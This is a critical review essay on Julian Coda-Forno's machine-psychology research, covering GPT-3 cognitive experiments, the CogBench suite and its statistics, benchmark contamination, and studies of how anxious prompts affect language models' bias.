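# Julian Coda-Forno's case for machine psychology and its critics

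## Coda-Forno and the argument for psychological experiments on language models

Machine psychology is the study of AI models through behavioral experiments based on those that psychologists run with people and animals. Researchers give a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) a written gamble, puzzle or game, record its choices, and infer from their pattern how the model approached the task. Julian Coda-Forno, a machine-learning researcher in Munich, has led several such studies since 2023. In them he argues that test scores alone reveal too little about how a model behaves.

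According to Coda-Forno's curriculum vitae (2024), he took a first degree in aerospace engineering at Manchester and a master's in machine learning at University College London. In August 2022 he began a doctorate under Eric Schulz, who works between cognitive science and machine learning and was then in Tübingen, with Jane X. Wang of Google DeepMind as second supervisor. His subject was meta-reinforcement learning, the attempt to build agents that learn by trial and error and apply what they learned in one task to the next. The profile *Julian Coda-Forno* from ELLIS, the European research network behind the doctoral program, describes the language-model studies as first projects meant to give him a grounding in cognitive science before he went back to building agents. Coda-Forno writes in *About me* that he aims to understand human cognition better and to use those insights in machine learning.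 His one listed invited talk, at a Harvard seminar in 2024, was a tutorial on meta-learning, so his views on machine psychology have to be taken from the papers.

Schulz moved to the research center Helmholtz Munich in December 2023, and Coda-Forno's affiliation changed too. During an internship at Meta, Coda-Forno began studying how models reason internally. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model reasons better when a second network feeds it intermediate results as internal signals instead of words. A single network with the same number of extra internal slots did nearly as well, and they concluded that the two-network design mostly added computation. He is also a co-author on larger projects, including Centaur, a model of human cognition listed in his *Publications*, and *Post-training makes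 large language models less human-like*, a paper by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) with dozens of authors.

The latest information about Coda-Forno's position is from April 2026, when he listed his affiliations as the Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz Munich and described himself as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. His doctorate was due to end in August 2026. No thesis seems to have appeared. The online bibliography *Julian Coda-Forno* has none among its 2026 entries, the latest of which is from May.

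### The argument against scores alone

The usual way to assess a language model is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, in subjects such as arithmetic or programming. The model's score is a performance metric, which measures how well it did and lets developers rank models and check whether a new version beats the old one. A behavioral metric measures how the model went about the task, such as how much it explored or how much weight it gave to new evidence. The argument for measuring behavior as well as performance has four steps, not all of which come from Coda-Forno.

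1. A score hides the strategy behind it. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, wanted to know how a model solves a problem as well as whether it does. They added that models already beat people on most standard benchmarks, so that scores would tell researchers less and less.

2. Benchmarks become training targets. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, a test suite on which Coda-Forno was lead author, blamed the focus on performance for this. Once developers work to raise a number, a higher number is weaker evidence of the ability it stood for.

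3. Psychology already has validated experiments that separate one strategy from another. This is the main claim of Coda-Forno and colleagues for their suite. Psychologists have used the experiments on people for decades, and a program can write many of them afresh for each run.

4. Knowing the strategy should help researchers predict how a model will generalize and where it will fail. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, supply this step. Coda-Forno is not among the authors of that paper, though both his supervisors are, along with his frequent collaborators Marcel Binz and Zeynep Akata.

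The claim that a score can hide a strategy is almost a matter of logic, since two players can win equally often by different means. The worry about training targets is also sound, but it applies to behavioral metrics too once someone publishes them as a benchmark and developers start to care about the result. Procedural generation, in which a program produces fresh test items, keeps a model from memorizing the exact items but does not stop a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. The validation evidence concerns people, and Coda-Forno and colleagues left it to future work to show that their tasks predict what language models do elsewhere. Most of the practical value lies in the promise about generalization and failure, but in *Machine Psychology* this is a hoped-for benefit with little evidence yet to support it.

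### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

Coda-Forno joined a line of work that began with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Binz and Schulz treated the model as a participant in a psychology experiment, in a study they posted as a preprint in 2022 and published in the journal *PNAS* in 2023. They started with twelve vignettes, many of them famous, each describing a short hypothetical situation and ending in a question. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make. In one vignette, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

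GPT-3 made serious mistakes when the experimenters changed the vignettes slightly. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. Asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In a card puzzle, it had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. It chose correctly when the cards were in their usual order but wrongly when the experimenters reordered them. When they wrote that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, which makes no sense, the model still priced the ball at 10 cents. People rarely make such mistakes. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3's good results were hard to interpret because its training data probably included the famous versions of the problems or similar ones.

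They therefore moved to procedurally generated tasks, and one of these gives the clearest support for examining more than the score. In the horizon task, a player chooses between two slot machines with noisy payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, sometimes assigning three to one machine and one to the other. The player then has either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine makes sense when six choices remain, because the player can use what they learn, but makes little sense when only one remains. A player who tries it more often in the long games, as people do, is exploring on purpose, which psychologists call directed exploration.

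The number of choices left had no detectable effect on how often GPT-3 tried the less familiar machine (P = .58). Yet it played better than the human subjects overall. Its average regret, the gap between the expected payout of the best machine and that of the machine chosen, was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. Its score alone gave no sign that it lacked the strategy the task was built to detect.

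The two-step task separates two ways of learning from reward. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise, and then trades with an alien who may hand over treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever came before a reward. A model-based learner tracks where each ship usually goes. If it finds treasure on a planet its ship rarely reaches, it switches to the other ship, which goes there more often. GPT-3 showed the model-based pattern. In a test of causal reasoning, however, it made identical predictions for two causal structures that require different predictions.

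Wording still mattered in these tasks, though less than in the vignettes. Binz and Schulz ran twelve versions of the horizon task, varying the currency, the labels and the cover story. GPT-3 beat chance in all twelve and beat people in eleven. But when investment funds replaced the casino and the options kept their original letter labels, the model began to favor the option it had seen more often. Procedural generation had dealt with memorized items but only partly removed prompt sensitivity, the tendency of answers to shift with wording that should not matter.

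GPT-3 is several generations old, and its failures don't show what systems could do in late 2026. The same is true of the results from the first study of this kind that Coda-Forno led and presented at a major machine-learning conference, *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023). In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its internal weights. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues asked whether a run of similar tasks would make the model better at learning the next one.

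Coda-Forno and his colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 five consecutive prediction problems, each with five pairs of numbers generated by a straight line plus noise. GPT-3's initial predictions favored rising lines with positive values, so the researchers used falling lines with negative values. Its errors shrank from one problem to the next, and after two problems, its predictions before seeing any data had shifted toward falling lines. In a slot-machine version, its estimate of the average reward dropped from about 545 points before the first game to about 6 at the end, close to the true range. It also picked the machine that looked better so far more consistently. A table of scores would have shown the improvement, but the behavioral analysis also linked it to changes in GPT-3's initial estimates and strategy.

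Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks were simple and short. GPT-4, which was released while they were working, did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the real-world data they tried last. If a few earlier problems in the prompt can change a model's strategy, then a behavioral metric describes the model together with the contents of its prompt, which complicates any attempt to describe the model's character.

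### Self-report and behavioral experiment

Psychologists can learn about a subject in two broad ways. They can use self-report, such as a questionnaire that asks people to rate how often they worry, or they can set up a situation in which different dispositions lead to different choices and observe what the subject chooses. Self-report is very tempting with a language model because the model will answer fluently.

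Hagendorff and colleagues trust experiments more than questionnaires. They write that self-reports are of doubtful reliability even in people, and that a model's answers about its personality or morality change so readily with the prompt that other researchers use differently prompted models to stand in for different social groups. They would still use questionnaires to describe a model's default answers or to measure how easily a prompt can steer it, but they would take the results to describe one model under one prompt, not a lasting trait.

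A behavioral experiment, as they describe it, starts from the hypothesis that a subject with a certain ability or internal representation will behave differently from one without it. The experimenter needs controls to rule out other explanations for the behavior. The GPT-3 vignettes didn't control for this adequately, since the model could have produced the right answers from memory. The experimenter also has to interpret failures carefully. People who can add still make mistakes on easy sums, and a model may likewise fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

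The contrast is real, but it is less sharp for language models than for people. With a person, an experimenter can compare what someone writes on a form with what they do when money is at stake. A text-only model produces text in both cases, and the investment version of the horizon task showed that wording can change choices as well as self-descriptions. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore want researchers to test many versions of each task. Experiments still add structure, because echoing a familiar phrase can more easily produce a single answer about oneself than a pattern across hundreds of choices. Coda-Forno's own work uses both methods. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) began with a psychiatric questionnaire and then turned to a separate test of social bias.

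### Behavior, internals and change over time

Another objection is that researchers don't need to treat a neural network as a black box, because they can inspect every weight. Mechanistic interpretability works this way, trying to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings. Hagendorff and colleagues see value in both approaches and give several reasons for keeping the behavioral one. Users interact with a model through its behavior, so behavior is what people ultimately care about. It is often too complex to predict from what researchers currently understand about the weights. Many interesting behaviors appear only in very large models, and behavioral experiments are no harder to design for large models than for small ones. Academics can also run these experiments on commercial systems whose internals the companies keep secret.

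Schulz put the case more bluntly in Helmholtz Munich's interview *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies* (2024), calling the models essentially a black box that nobody can understand from the weights alone. He said the biggest challenge in his research was "convincing people that machine psychology is a serious and valuable field." He had in mind skeptics who doubt that machines think like humans. Their doubt weakens the case for machine psychology less than he implied, because researchers can measure whether a model explores without assuming that it thinks like a person.

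*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), Coda-Forno's most recent paper as lead author, shows why behavioral evidence should be combined with evidence from inside the model. It studies the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned from its training text that a particular person directed a film may be unable to name the director when given the film. Under ordinary training, accuracy on such reversed questions was near zero. Two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in raised accuracy to 100% on the simplest data and to between 17% and 86% on two harder sets. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that these models had learned a single fact they could use in either direction.

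The internal measurements suggested a different conclusion. The network's activity for a fact and for its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and another. Coda-Forno and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had stored two separate entries, though they did not rule out a more complicated link that a simple classifier would miss. Even so, the case limits the first step of the argument for machine psychology, because behavior can reveal more than a score does without showing which mechanism produced it.

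In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that researchers give the same tasks to successive generations of models and use the results as a baseline for extrapolating how reasoning abilities develop. This might help AI safety researchers anticipate what future models will be able to do. The proposal is sensible, but reusing tests conflicts with the paper's advice to use new ones to avoid contamination, the presence of a test or of text about it in the training data. For example, several studies found that human-like reasoning biases, common in earlier models, had largely vanished from the newest ones, but Hagendorff and colleagues could not say whether the newer models reasoned better or had seen the tests.

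## CogBench: measuring how a model solves a task

CogBench is a set of seven psychology experiments, rewritten as text, that researchers can run on any language model. It is Coda-Forno's fullest attempt to put the argument for behavioral metrics into practice, with Binz, Wang and Schulz as co-authors. The preprint of 28 February 2024 covers 35 models. The final version, published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 40, and its abstract gives the same main findings.

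The model receives each experiment as a written prompt. In a slot-machine game, the prompt gives the rules and the payouts so far, then ends with the word "Machine" so that the model only has to supply a letter. A program adds the choice and its result to the prompt and sends it back, so any learning is in-context learning, meaning that it comes from the text of the prompt. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the experimenters set it to zero so that the same prompt gets the same answer.

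| Experiment | What the player does | Performance metric | Behavioral metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which of two urns a ball came from | Closeness to the correct probability | Prior weighting, likelihood weighting |
| Horizon task | Picks between two slot machines, with one or six free choices | Average payout | Directed exploration, random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Picks between two machines that swap payouts every 18 to 22 rounds, and reports confidence | Share of correct picks | Meta-cognition |
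| Instrumental learning | Learns the payouts of two machines in each of four casinos | Average winnings | Learning rate, optimism bias |
| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship, then an alien to trade with | Treasures received | Model-basedness |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money sooner and money later | None | Temporal discounting |
| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon for points, and loses them if it bursts | Average points | Risk-taking |

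Several of the behavioral metrics, such as the learning rate, come from fitting a small mathematical model to the player's choices. If a player with a learning rate of 0.3 expects a machine to pay 50 cents on average and it pays a dollar, the player closes 30% of the gap and now expects 65 cents. The optimism bias is the learning rate after good surprises minus the learning rate after bad ones, so a player who updates by 0.3 after a win and 0.1 after a loss has a bias of 0.2. The ten values together make up a language model's computational phenotype, a term psychiatry researchers already used for individual people.

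Coda-Forno and colleagues rescaled every metric so that 0 stands for an agent that chooses at random and 1 for the average person. On a performance metric, higher is better. On a behavioral metric, a value of 2 means only that the model is twice as far from random play as the average person, which may be good or bad. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, a later test suite, point out that CogBench uses human data only as averages for scaling. Because the scale leaves out how much people differ from one another, a reader can't tell whether a model at 1.5 falls within the human range. The tasks were also not always the same for people and models. In the restless bandit, people played 400 rounds and models about 80, because some models could not take in a longer prompt.

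### The urn task in numbers

In the probabilistic reasoning task, a wheel of fortune selects one of two urns, F or J, and someone draws a ball from it. The player knows how much of the wheel belongs to each urn (the prior) and how many red and blue balls each urn holds (the likelihoods). After seeing the ball's color, the player estimates the probability that it came from urn F.

Suppose that seven of the wheel's ten sections belong to F, that six in ten of F's balls are red, and that four in ten of J's are. The ball drawn is red. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for F and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for J. The probability that the ball came from F is therefore 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78.

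To describe players who depart from the rule, CogBench fits this equation to their answers:

log-odds of the answer = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the prior + β₂ × log of the likelihood ratio

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The likelihood ratio here is 0.6 / 0.4. The prior weighting is β₁ and the likelihood weighting is β₂. For a perfect reasoner, both weightings are 1 and the constant β₀ is 0.

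An imaginary agent might use the prior correctly but give the evidence one fifth of its proper weight. Its log-odds would be 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.928, or a probability of 0.72. The performance metric is 1 minus the distance from the correct answer, so the agent would score 0.94 on this problem despite giving the ball little weight. A second imaginary agent, which gives the evidence full weight and the prior a weight of 0.62, would also answer 0.72. The equation can distinguish the two agents only after they have answered many problems with different wheels and urns.

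This illustration makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. If the prior is 0.6 and the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, the correct answer is 0.86, and the agent that neglects evidence answers 0.66, so its score falls to 0.81. CogBench contains problems of both kinds, so this agent would lose some points overall, but readers could not tell why from the score.

Real models behaved somewhat like the first agent. The preprint discusses seven well-known models in detail, including GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2-70. All seven did well on the urn task, and all gave far more weight to the prior than to the ball. People give the two about equal weight, but too little to each.

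### Equal scores and different play

In the preprint, GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached human level on five of the six performance metrics, but none of the seven models was human-like on most of the behavioral metrics.

The horizon task shows the gap most clearly. Binz and Schulz had already found that GPT-3 could beat people at it without exploring on purpose, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found much the same in newer models. Six of the seven models, all but Google's text-bison, outscored people, mainly by staying with the machine that had paid better. Only LLaMA-2-70-chat showed more random exploration than people. Even that result is hard to interpret, because random exploration is supposed to mean adding noise to one's choices, and a model at temperature zero adds none. If a player can beat the average person without exploring, then exploration earns little in games this short.

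In the balloon task, LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version got the same score with opposite risk-taking. This can happen because a player who never pumps earns nothing, and neither does a player who pumps until every balloon bursts. Most models were at one of these two extremes, which Coda-Forno and colleagues took as a sign that models struggle to grasp risk. They had to change the measure usually used for humans, which leaves out burst balloons, because some models burst all of them.

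The balloon result is a good example of what a score can hide, but "risk-taking" may overstate what the two models did. The published example prompt asks for 1 to skip and 0 to inflate, so a model with a fixed preference for one digit would look completely timid or reckless without responding to risk at all. Coda-Forno and colleagues shuffled the balloons' letters to guard against such preferences, but they describe no similar step for the digits. People who inflate the balloons more also tend to report taking more risks in everyday life, but nobody had yet shown such a link for models.

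The two-step task is a harder case for CogBench. Model-based and model-free players earn the same reward on average, so the score should not indicate which strategy a player used. Yet the proprietary models that could solve the task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was much more so. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that performance on this task can indicate behavior. That may hold for the models they tested, perhaps because weak models fail both to score well and to use a model-based strategy, but the task's design gives no reason to expect it in general.

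### Size, training and openness

With dozens of models, the researchers could also test which features of a model are associated with which behaviors. They used multilevel regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while accounting for the fact that some models are related. For example, LLaMA-2-70-chat is a further-trained version of LLaMA-2-70, so the two do not count as independent evidence. In the results, β is the estimated effect and z is that estimate divided by its standard error. A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

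In the preprint, models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored better (β = 0.277, z = 14.1) and were more model-based (β = 0.481, z = 4.2). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that adjusts a model toward answers people prefer, was associated with better meta-cognition (β = 0.461, z = 5.9). The amount of training data and the use of code in training made no clear difference to how well models performed or how model-based they were.

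Open models took fewer risks than proprietary models (β = −0.612, z = −11.4). This surprised the researchers, who had expected proprietary models to be more cautious because companies often place hidden text, called a preprompt, before the user's question to steer the model toward safe behavior.

The preprint probably misprints the margin of error for the effect of model size on performance. It gives the effect as 0.277 ± 0.39, a range that includes zero and contradicts the z of 14.1. In the other three regressions, the number after the ± sign is 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% interval. The same calculation gives ±0.039 here, so the decimal point is most likely misplaced and the finding is unaffected.

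The choice of models is a bigger problem. Of the 35 in the preprint, 24 belong to the LLaMA-2 family and only six are proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The comparison of open and proprietary models therefore mostly compares one Meta family with the products of three companies, which differ from it in much more than openness. It also doesn't test the preprompt explanation, since the researchers could not see what preprompts the companies used. The finding about code rests on three models, all versions of CodeLlama. Some of the model features are also uncertain. The preprint lists GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, a figure OpenAI had not published. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps could make the regressions less precise.

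The preprint's evidence that RLHF makes models more human-like looks stronger on a two-dimensional map than in the ten metrics the map is based on. The map was made with UMAP, a method that generally keeps similar models close together but can distort longer distances. Models with RLHF appear about twice as close to people as models without it on the map, but they are only 11.7% closer on average in the original metrics. Coda-Forno and colleagues report both figures and warn that UMAP is mainly for visualization, yet they still count the hypothesis as supported. An average difference of 11.7% is modest support, especially since the two groups of models also differ in size and family.

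Later work that Coda-Forno co-authored suggests the opposite. Binz and colleagues assembled transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people and measured how well models predicted each person's choices. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models, and so did models trained to reason. The effects were small (0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, respectively), but in the Qwen family the gap between instruction-trained and base models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

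Both results can be true. CogBench compares a model's own play with the average person's, and a model could move closer to that average while getting worse at predicting individuals. But the 2026 study is stronger evidence on whether this kind of training makes models human-like, because it has far more human data and compares models directly with their own base versions.

### Two ways of prompting

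Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested two common additions to a prompt on five models. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason through the problem in smaller steps. Step-back prompting asks it to identify the general principles first and then apply them. In the preprint, chain-of-thought raised accuracy on the urn task by 9.01% and step-back raised it by 3.10%. Step-back had the larger effect on model-basedness, raising it by 118.59%, compared with 64.59% for chain-of-thought.

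The researchers suggest that working in steps helps with calculation, while abstraction helps a model represent a task's structure. This is plausible, but they call the analysis an initial observation, and it covers only two metrics. The large percentages for model-basedness are also changes in a regression coefficient, which can easily double if it starts small. The additions changed more than the style of reasoning, since a model could write up to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, whereas in the standard benchmark it answers with a single token. The researchers tested so few models partly because some ignored the length limit or produced chaotic output. Still, the experiment shows that a few added sentences can change a behavioral metric substantially.

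### Contamination and newly generated games

Theory-of-mind stories, which test whether someone can keep track of what another person believes, raised the same contamination problem as the GPT-3 vignettes. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models passed these tests at about the level of nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories slightly without changing the principle, and the model failed. In one type of story, a character finds a container whose label does not match its contents, and the character should believe the label. Ullman made the container transparent, so the character could see what was inside.

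Failing the altered story suggests, but does not prove, that the model had learned the familiar version and repeated its usual ending. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, judges that GPT-4 had probably seen earlier theory-of-mind tests in training. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model could lack this common sense whether or not it had memorized the original story.

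CogBench's defense is to generate tasks procedurally, which it does in six of its seven experiments. The exception is temporal discounting, which uses fixed questions from a published study, such as whether the player would take $500 now or $550 in a year.

The defense works better for scores than for behavioral metrics. New payouts in every horizon game protect against memorized answers, but much less against a memorized account of how people play. The human pattern, exploring more when more choices remain, is the same in every game, and psychologists published it in 2014. A model that recognized the task could reproduce the pattern from what it had read. Recognizing it would not be hard, since CogBench follows the prompts that Binz and Schulz had already published for the horizon and two-step tasks.

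There is some evidence that copying published findings did not drive the 2024 results. A model that copied the findings would have explored in the horizon task and given the prior and the ball similar weight, and most of the models did neither. The concern is greater for newer models, whose training data may include CogBench itself. If one of them has a very human-like phenotype, researchers will need to rule out imitation before drawing strong conclusions from it. They could start by putting the same game into an unfamiliar setting.

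### Newer models

The models named in the preprint date from 2023 or earlier, so its results are weak evidence about the systems in use in late 2026. Reruns on newer models are scarce. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran all seven experiments on the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family from 2025. They ran only one session of about 100 trials for the horizon task and one of about 25 for the two-step task.

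The central finding reappeared in the largest model. Without its reasoning mode, the 32-billion-parameter model earned 1.97 on the horizon task, far above the human average of 1, while its directed exploration was −1.13, below random play. The link between performance and model-basedness did not hold up as well. On the two-step task, the same model earned no more than a random player, yet its model-basedness was about three times the human value. Scores also did not rise steadily with size. They averaged −0.41, 1.18 and 0.01 across the experiments, from the smallest model to the largest, with standard errors between 0.43 and 0.76. With errors that large, these results neither refute nor support the earlier finding about size.

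Other researchers have built larger suites. *CogJev* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 24 published tasks, including the horizon, two-step, balloon and temporal discounting tasks. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open models on 13 experiments that CogBench does not use and compared the results with human data condition by condition. In one memory task, the player indicates when a letter matches the one two places earlier. Models, like people, wrongly reported a match more often for deliberately misleading letters than for ordinary ones. But models made this error on 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. A single metric for the effect of misleading letters would have made the models look more human than they were.

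Javadov and colleagues ran CogBench mainly to test a prompting method in which a model consults itself through a series of specialized prompts before each choice. With this method, the smallest Qwen3 model's directed exploration rose from 0.12, near random, to 1.36, above the human average, without any change to its weights. The largest model's directed exploration stayed below random.

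## The anxiety study: emotional prompts, unstable answers and human vocabulary

The emotional tone of a prompt can also change how a model behaves. *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) tested this on one OpenAI model with methods from psychiatry. A revision posted in October 2024, retitled *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, covered twelve models. Coda-Forno shares first authorship with Kristin Witte and Akshay Jagadish, and the other authors are Binz, Akata and Schulz. The two versions differ on the main question, whether anxious text makes a model more biased than ordinary text does.

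### Which models answer consistently

The researchers began with a questionnaire that measures a person's general tendency to be anxious. It has 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems," each with four possible answers, from "almost never" (1 point) to "almost always" (4 points). The model saw one statement at a time.

Prompt sensitivity can distort such a test. Hagendorff and colleagues describe a recency bias, for example, in which models rely too much on whatever comes near the end of the prompt. A model that always picked the last option would look calm or anxious depending on the order of the options. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore ran every statement with all 24 possible orders of the four answer options. They also reworded each statement, in case the original was in the training data, and did the same with the new wording, so one pass through the questionnaire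 takes 1,008 responses.

The October 2024 version kept a model only if the variance of its answers was below 0.4 and its answers to the original and reworded statements correlated above 0.5. A model that always picked the last option would give each of the four answers equally often across the 24 orders of the options, so its variance would be 1.25 and it would fail the first check. A model that split its answers evenly between "occasionally" and "often" would pass that check, with a variance of 0.25.

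Six of the twelve models passed. The supplementary table lists sixteen models, however, so the exact failure rate is unclear.

The researchers use the screening to address the criticism that a model's replies depend too much on wording to reveal anything stable. It does this reasonably well for the six models that passed. But half the models could not answer a simple questionnaire consistently, which is good evidence for the critics. The second check is also lenient. In the first version, GPT-3.5's answers to the original and reworded statements correlated at 0.52, which would barely pass the later cutoff. At that level, the answers to one wording account for only about 27% of the variation in the answers to the other.

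Studying only the models that pass makes the later results easier to interpret, but the results then cover fewer models. People use inconsistent models too, and a developer worried about anxious users would want to know how those models react. The screening selects models that answer the questionnaire consistently, but the outcome of interest is a different test, which a model could answer consistently even if it failed the screening. Whatever training made six models consistent may also have changed how they respond to questions about social groups, in which case the results would not apply to the rest.

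### Anxious text, neutral text and no text

The researchers next placed a preprompt before the questions. In the first version, they had GPT-3.5 write these texts, asking for about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious or, for the neutral condition, on a fact it knew. The October 2024 version compares anxious and neutral preprompts with no preprompt. In all six models, anxious texts led to higher anxiety scores than neutral ones.

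The bias test uses short scenes that leave out the information needed to answer a question. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the question is which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In the October 2024 version, any other answer counts as biased, including the grandson. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model guesses, and a preprompt that made it guess more often in either direction would appear to make it more prejudiced.

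Anxious preprompts (β = 0.62) and neutral preprompts (β = 0.71) both increased biased answers compared with no preprompt, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable. Higher anxiety scores after a preprompt were also associated with more biased answers (β = 0.08, p = .02). This association was positive in four of the six models.

These results support the claim that unrelated text placed before a question can make a model answer it worse. They give much weaker support to the claim that anxiety is responsible. Anxious texts raised the anxiety scores more than neutral ones did, so they should also have produced more bias if anxiety were the main cause. The link with the scores is small, and six coin tosses give four or more heads about a third of the time. The new title is literally true, since inducing anxiety can induce bias, but asking a model to state a fact can also induce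 bias.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also disclosed that they suspected the bias test had leaked into GPT-4's training data, citing OpenAI's report on the model. They kept GPT-4 as one of the six models. A model that had memorized "can't tell" as the right answer would show little bias under any preprompt, so a leak could hide a real effect in GPT-4. The bias questions are a fixed public set, so they lack the protection against leaks that procedural generation gives most of CogBench.

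### What changed from the first version

The case against anxious text was stronger in the first version. GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after anxious texts (β = 0.35), and slightly more biased answers after happy ones (β = 0.12), than after neutral ones. Anxious texts also led to more bias than happy ones in all five categories tested: age, gender, nationality, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. But there were only three texts of each kind, so one oddly worded text could have had a large influence. The bias test also had no condition without a preprompt.

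To see whether anxious texts were simply making GPT-3.5 more error-prone, the researchers added the missing information to each scene and kept only the scenes that the model then answered correctly. When they removed the information again, the model still switched to the biased answer more often after anxious texts. This rules out general confusion, though a greater tendency to guess would produce the same pattern.

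The second check used 30 new texts, graded from very happy to very anxious. The more anxious the requested text, the higher the anxiety score (r = 0.78), and texts with higher scores also led to more bias (r = 0.31, p = .003). That last p-value looks too small for 30 texts. With one average per text, a correlation of 0.31 would have a p-value of about .10, so the calculation must have used more than 30 data points.

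The claim about exploration came from a game with two slot machines, in which GPT-3.5 played 200 games of ten rounds after each text. The researchers fitted its choices with this equation:

probability of choosing machine 1 = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU)

V is how much better machine 1 has looked than machine 2 so far, TU is the total uncertainty about both machines, and RU is how much more uncertain machine 1 is than machine 2. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A large w₁ means the player exploits the better-looking machine. The weight w₂ measures random exploration, which here rises with total uncertainty, and w₃ measures directed exploration.

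After happy texts, GPT-3.5 exploited more than after anxious ones (β = 0.69) and explored less, both randomly (β = −0.99) and on purpose (β = −0.11). The paper's title states that anxiety increases exploration, but the comparison was between anxious and happy texts, so happy texts may have reduced exploration while anxious ones had no effect. The researchers also wrote that anxious and neutral texts led to similar winnings, yet they printed a p-value of .003 for the difference.

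The resemblance to people was also not as close as they suggested. They borrowed the game from Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2022), who had linked the bodily symptoms of anxiety in people to less directed exploration. GPT-3.5 showed slightly more directed exploration after anxious texts. The revision dropped exploration from the title and focused mainly on the bias test.

### Safety claims and relaxation exercises

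Coda-Forno and colleagues drew two lessons for safety. First, in clinics and other high-stakes settings, a model might become dangerous by giving more biased answers to a user who writes anxiously. Second, developers could use psychiatric tests to decide when a model needs correcting. If a model acted selfishly across many tasks and its questionnaire answers suggested megalomania, engineers could consider retraining it.

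The clinical warning is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The first version's preprompts were the model's own descriptions of what made it anxious, while a patient would describe their own fears and usually ask about them. The questions were multiple-choice items about strangers, not requests for medical advice. The researchers also advised people to describe problems as factually and neutrally as possible, but the October 2024 results instead suggest leaving out text the model doesn't need.

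The words "across many tasks" are a sensible safeguard in the retraining proposal. Questionnaire scores alone would be a poor reason to retrain a model, and it is still unclear whether they predict behavior elsewhere.

Three of the same researchers, Witte, Jagadish and Schulz, continued this work without Coda-Forno. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) asked whether GPT-4's anxiety scores would come back down after a relaxation exercise. They used a 20-item questionnaire about a person's current feelings, scored from 20 to 80. In people, a score up to 37 counts as low or no anxiety, and a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety.

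| Text before each question | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

The five stories described events such as a car accident, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger. Scores ranged from 61.6 after the accident to 77.2 after a military story used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. The most effective of the five relaxation exercises, which GPT-4 had written to suit chatbots, lowered the average score to 35.6. Scores for the military story still averaged 61.6 after relaxation. Neutral texts raised scores less than the stories did and lowered them less than the exercises did, so the changes depended partly on the content of the texts.

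The figure of 44.4 appears to be slightly too low. The printed average for one exercise, a sunset scene, is 47.6, but its five scores average 52.0. Correcting this raises the overall average after relaxation to 45.3, which is just inside the high range but still a drop of about a third.

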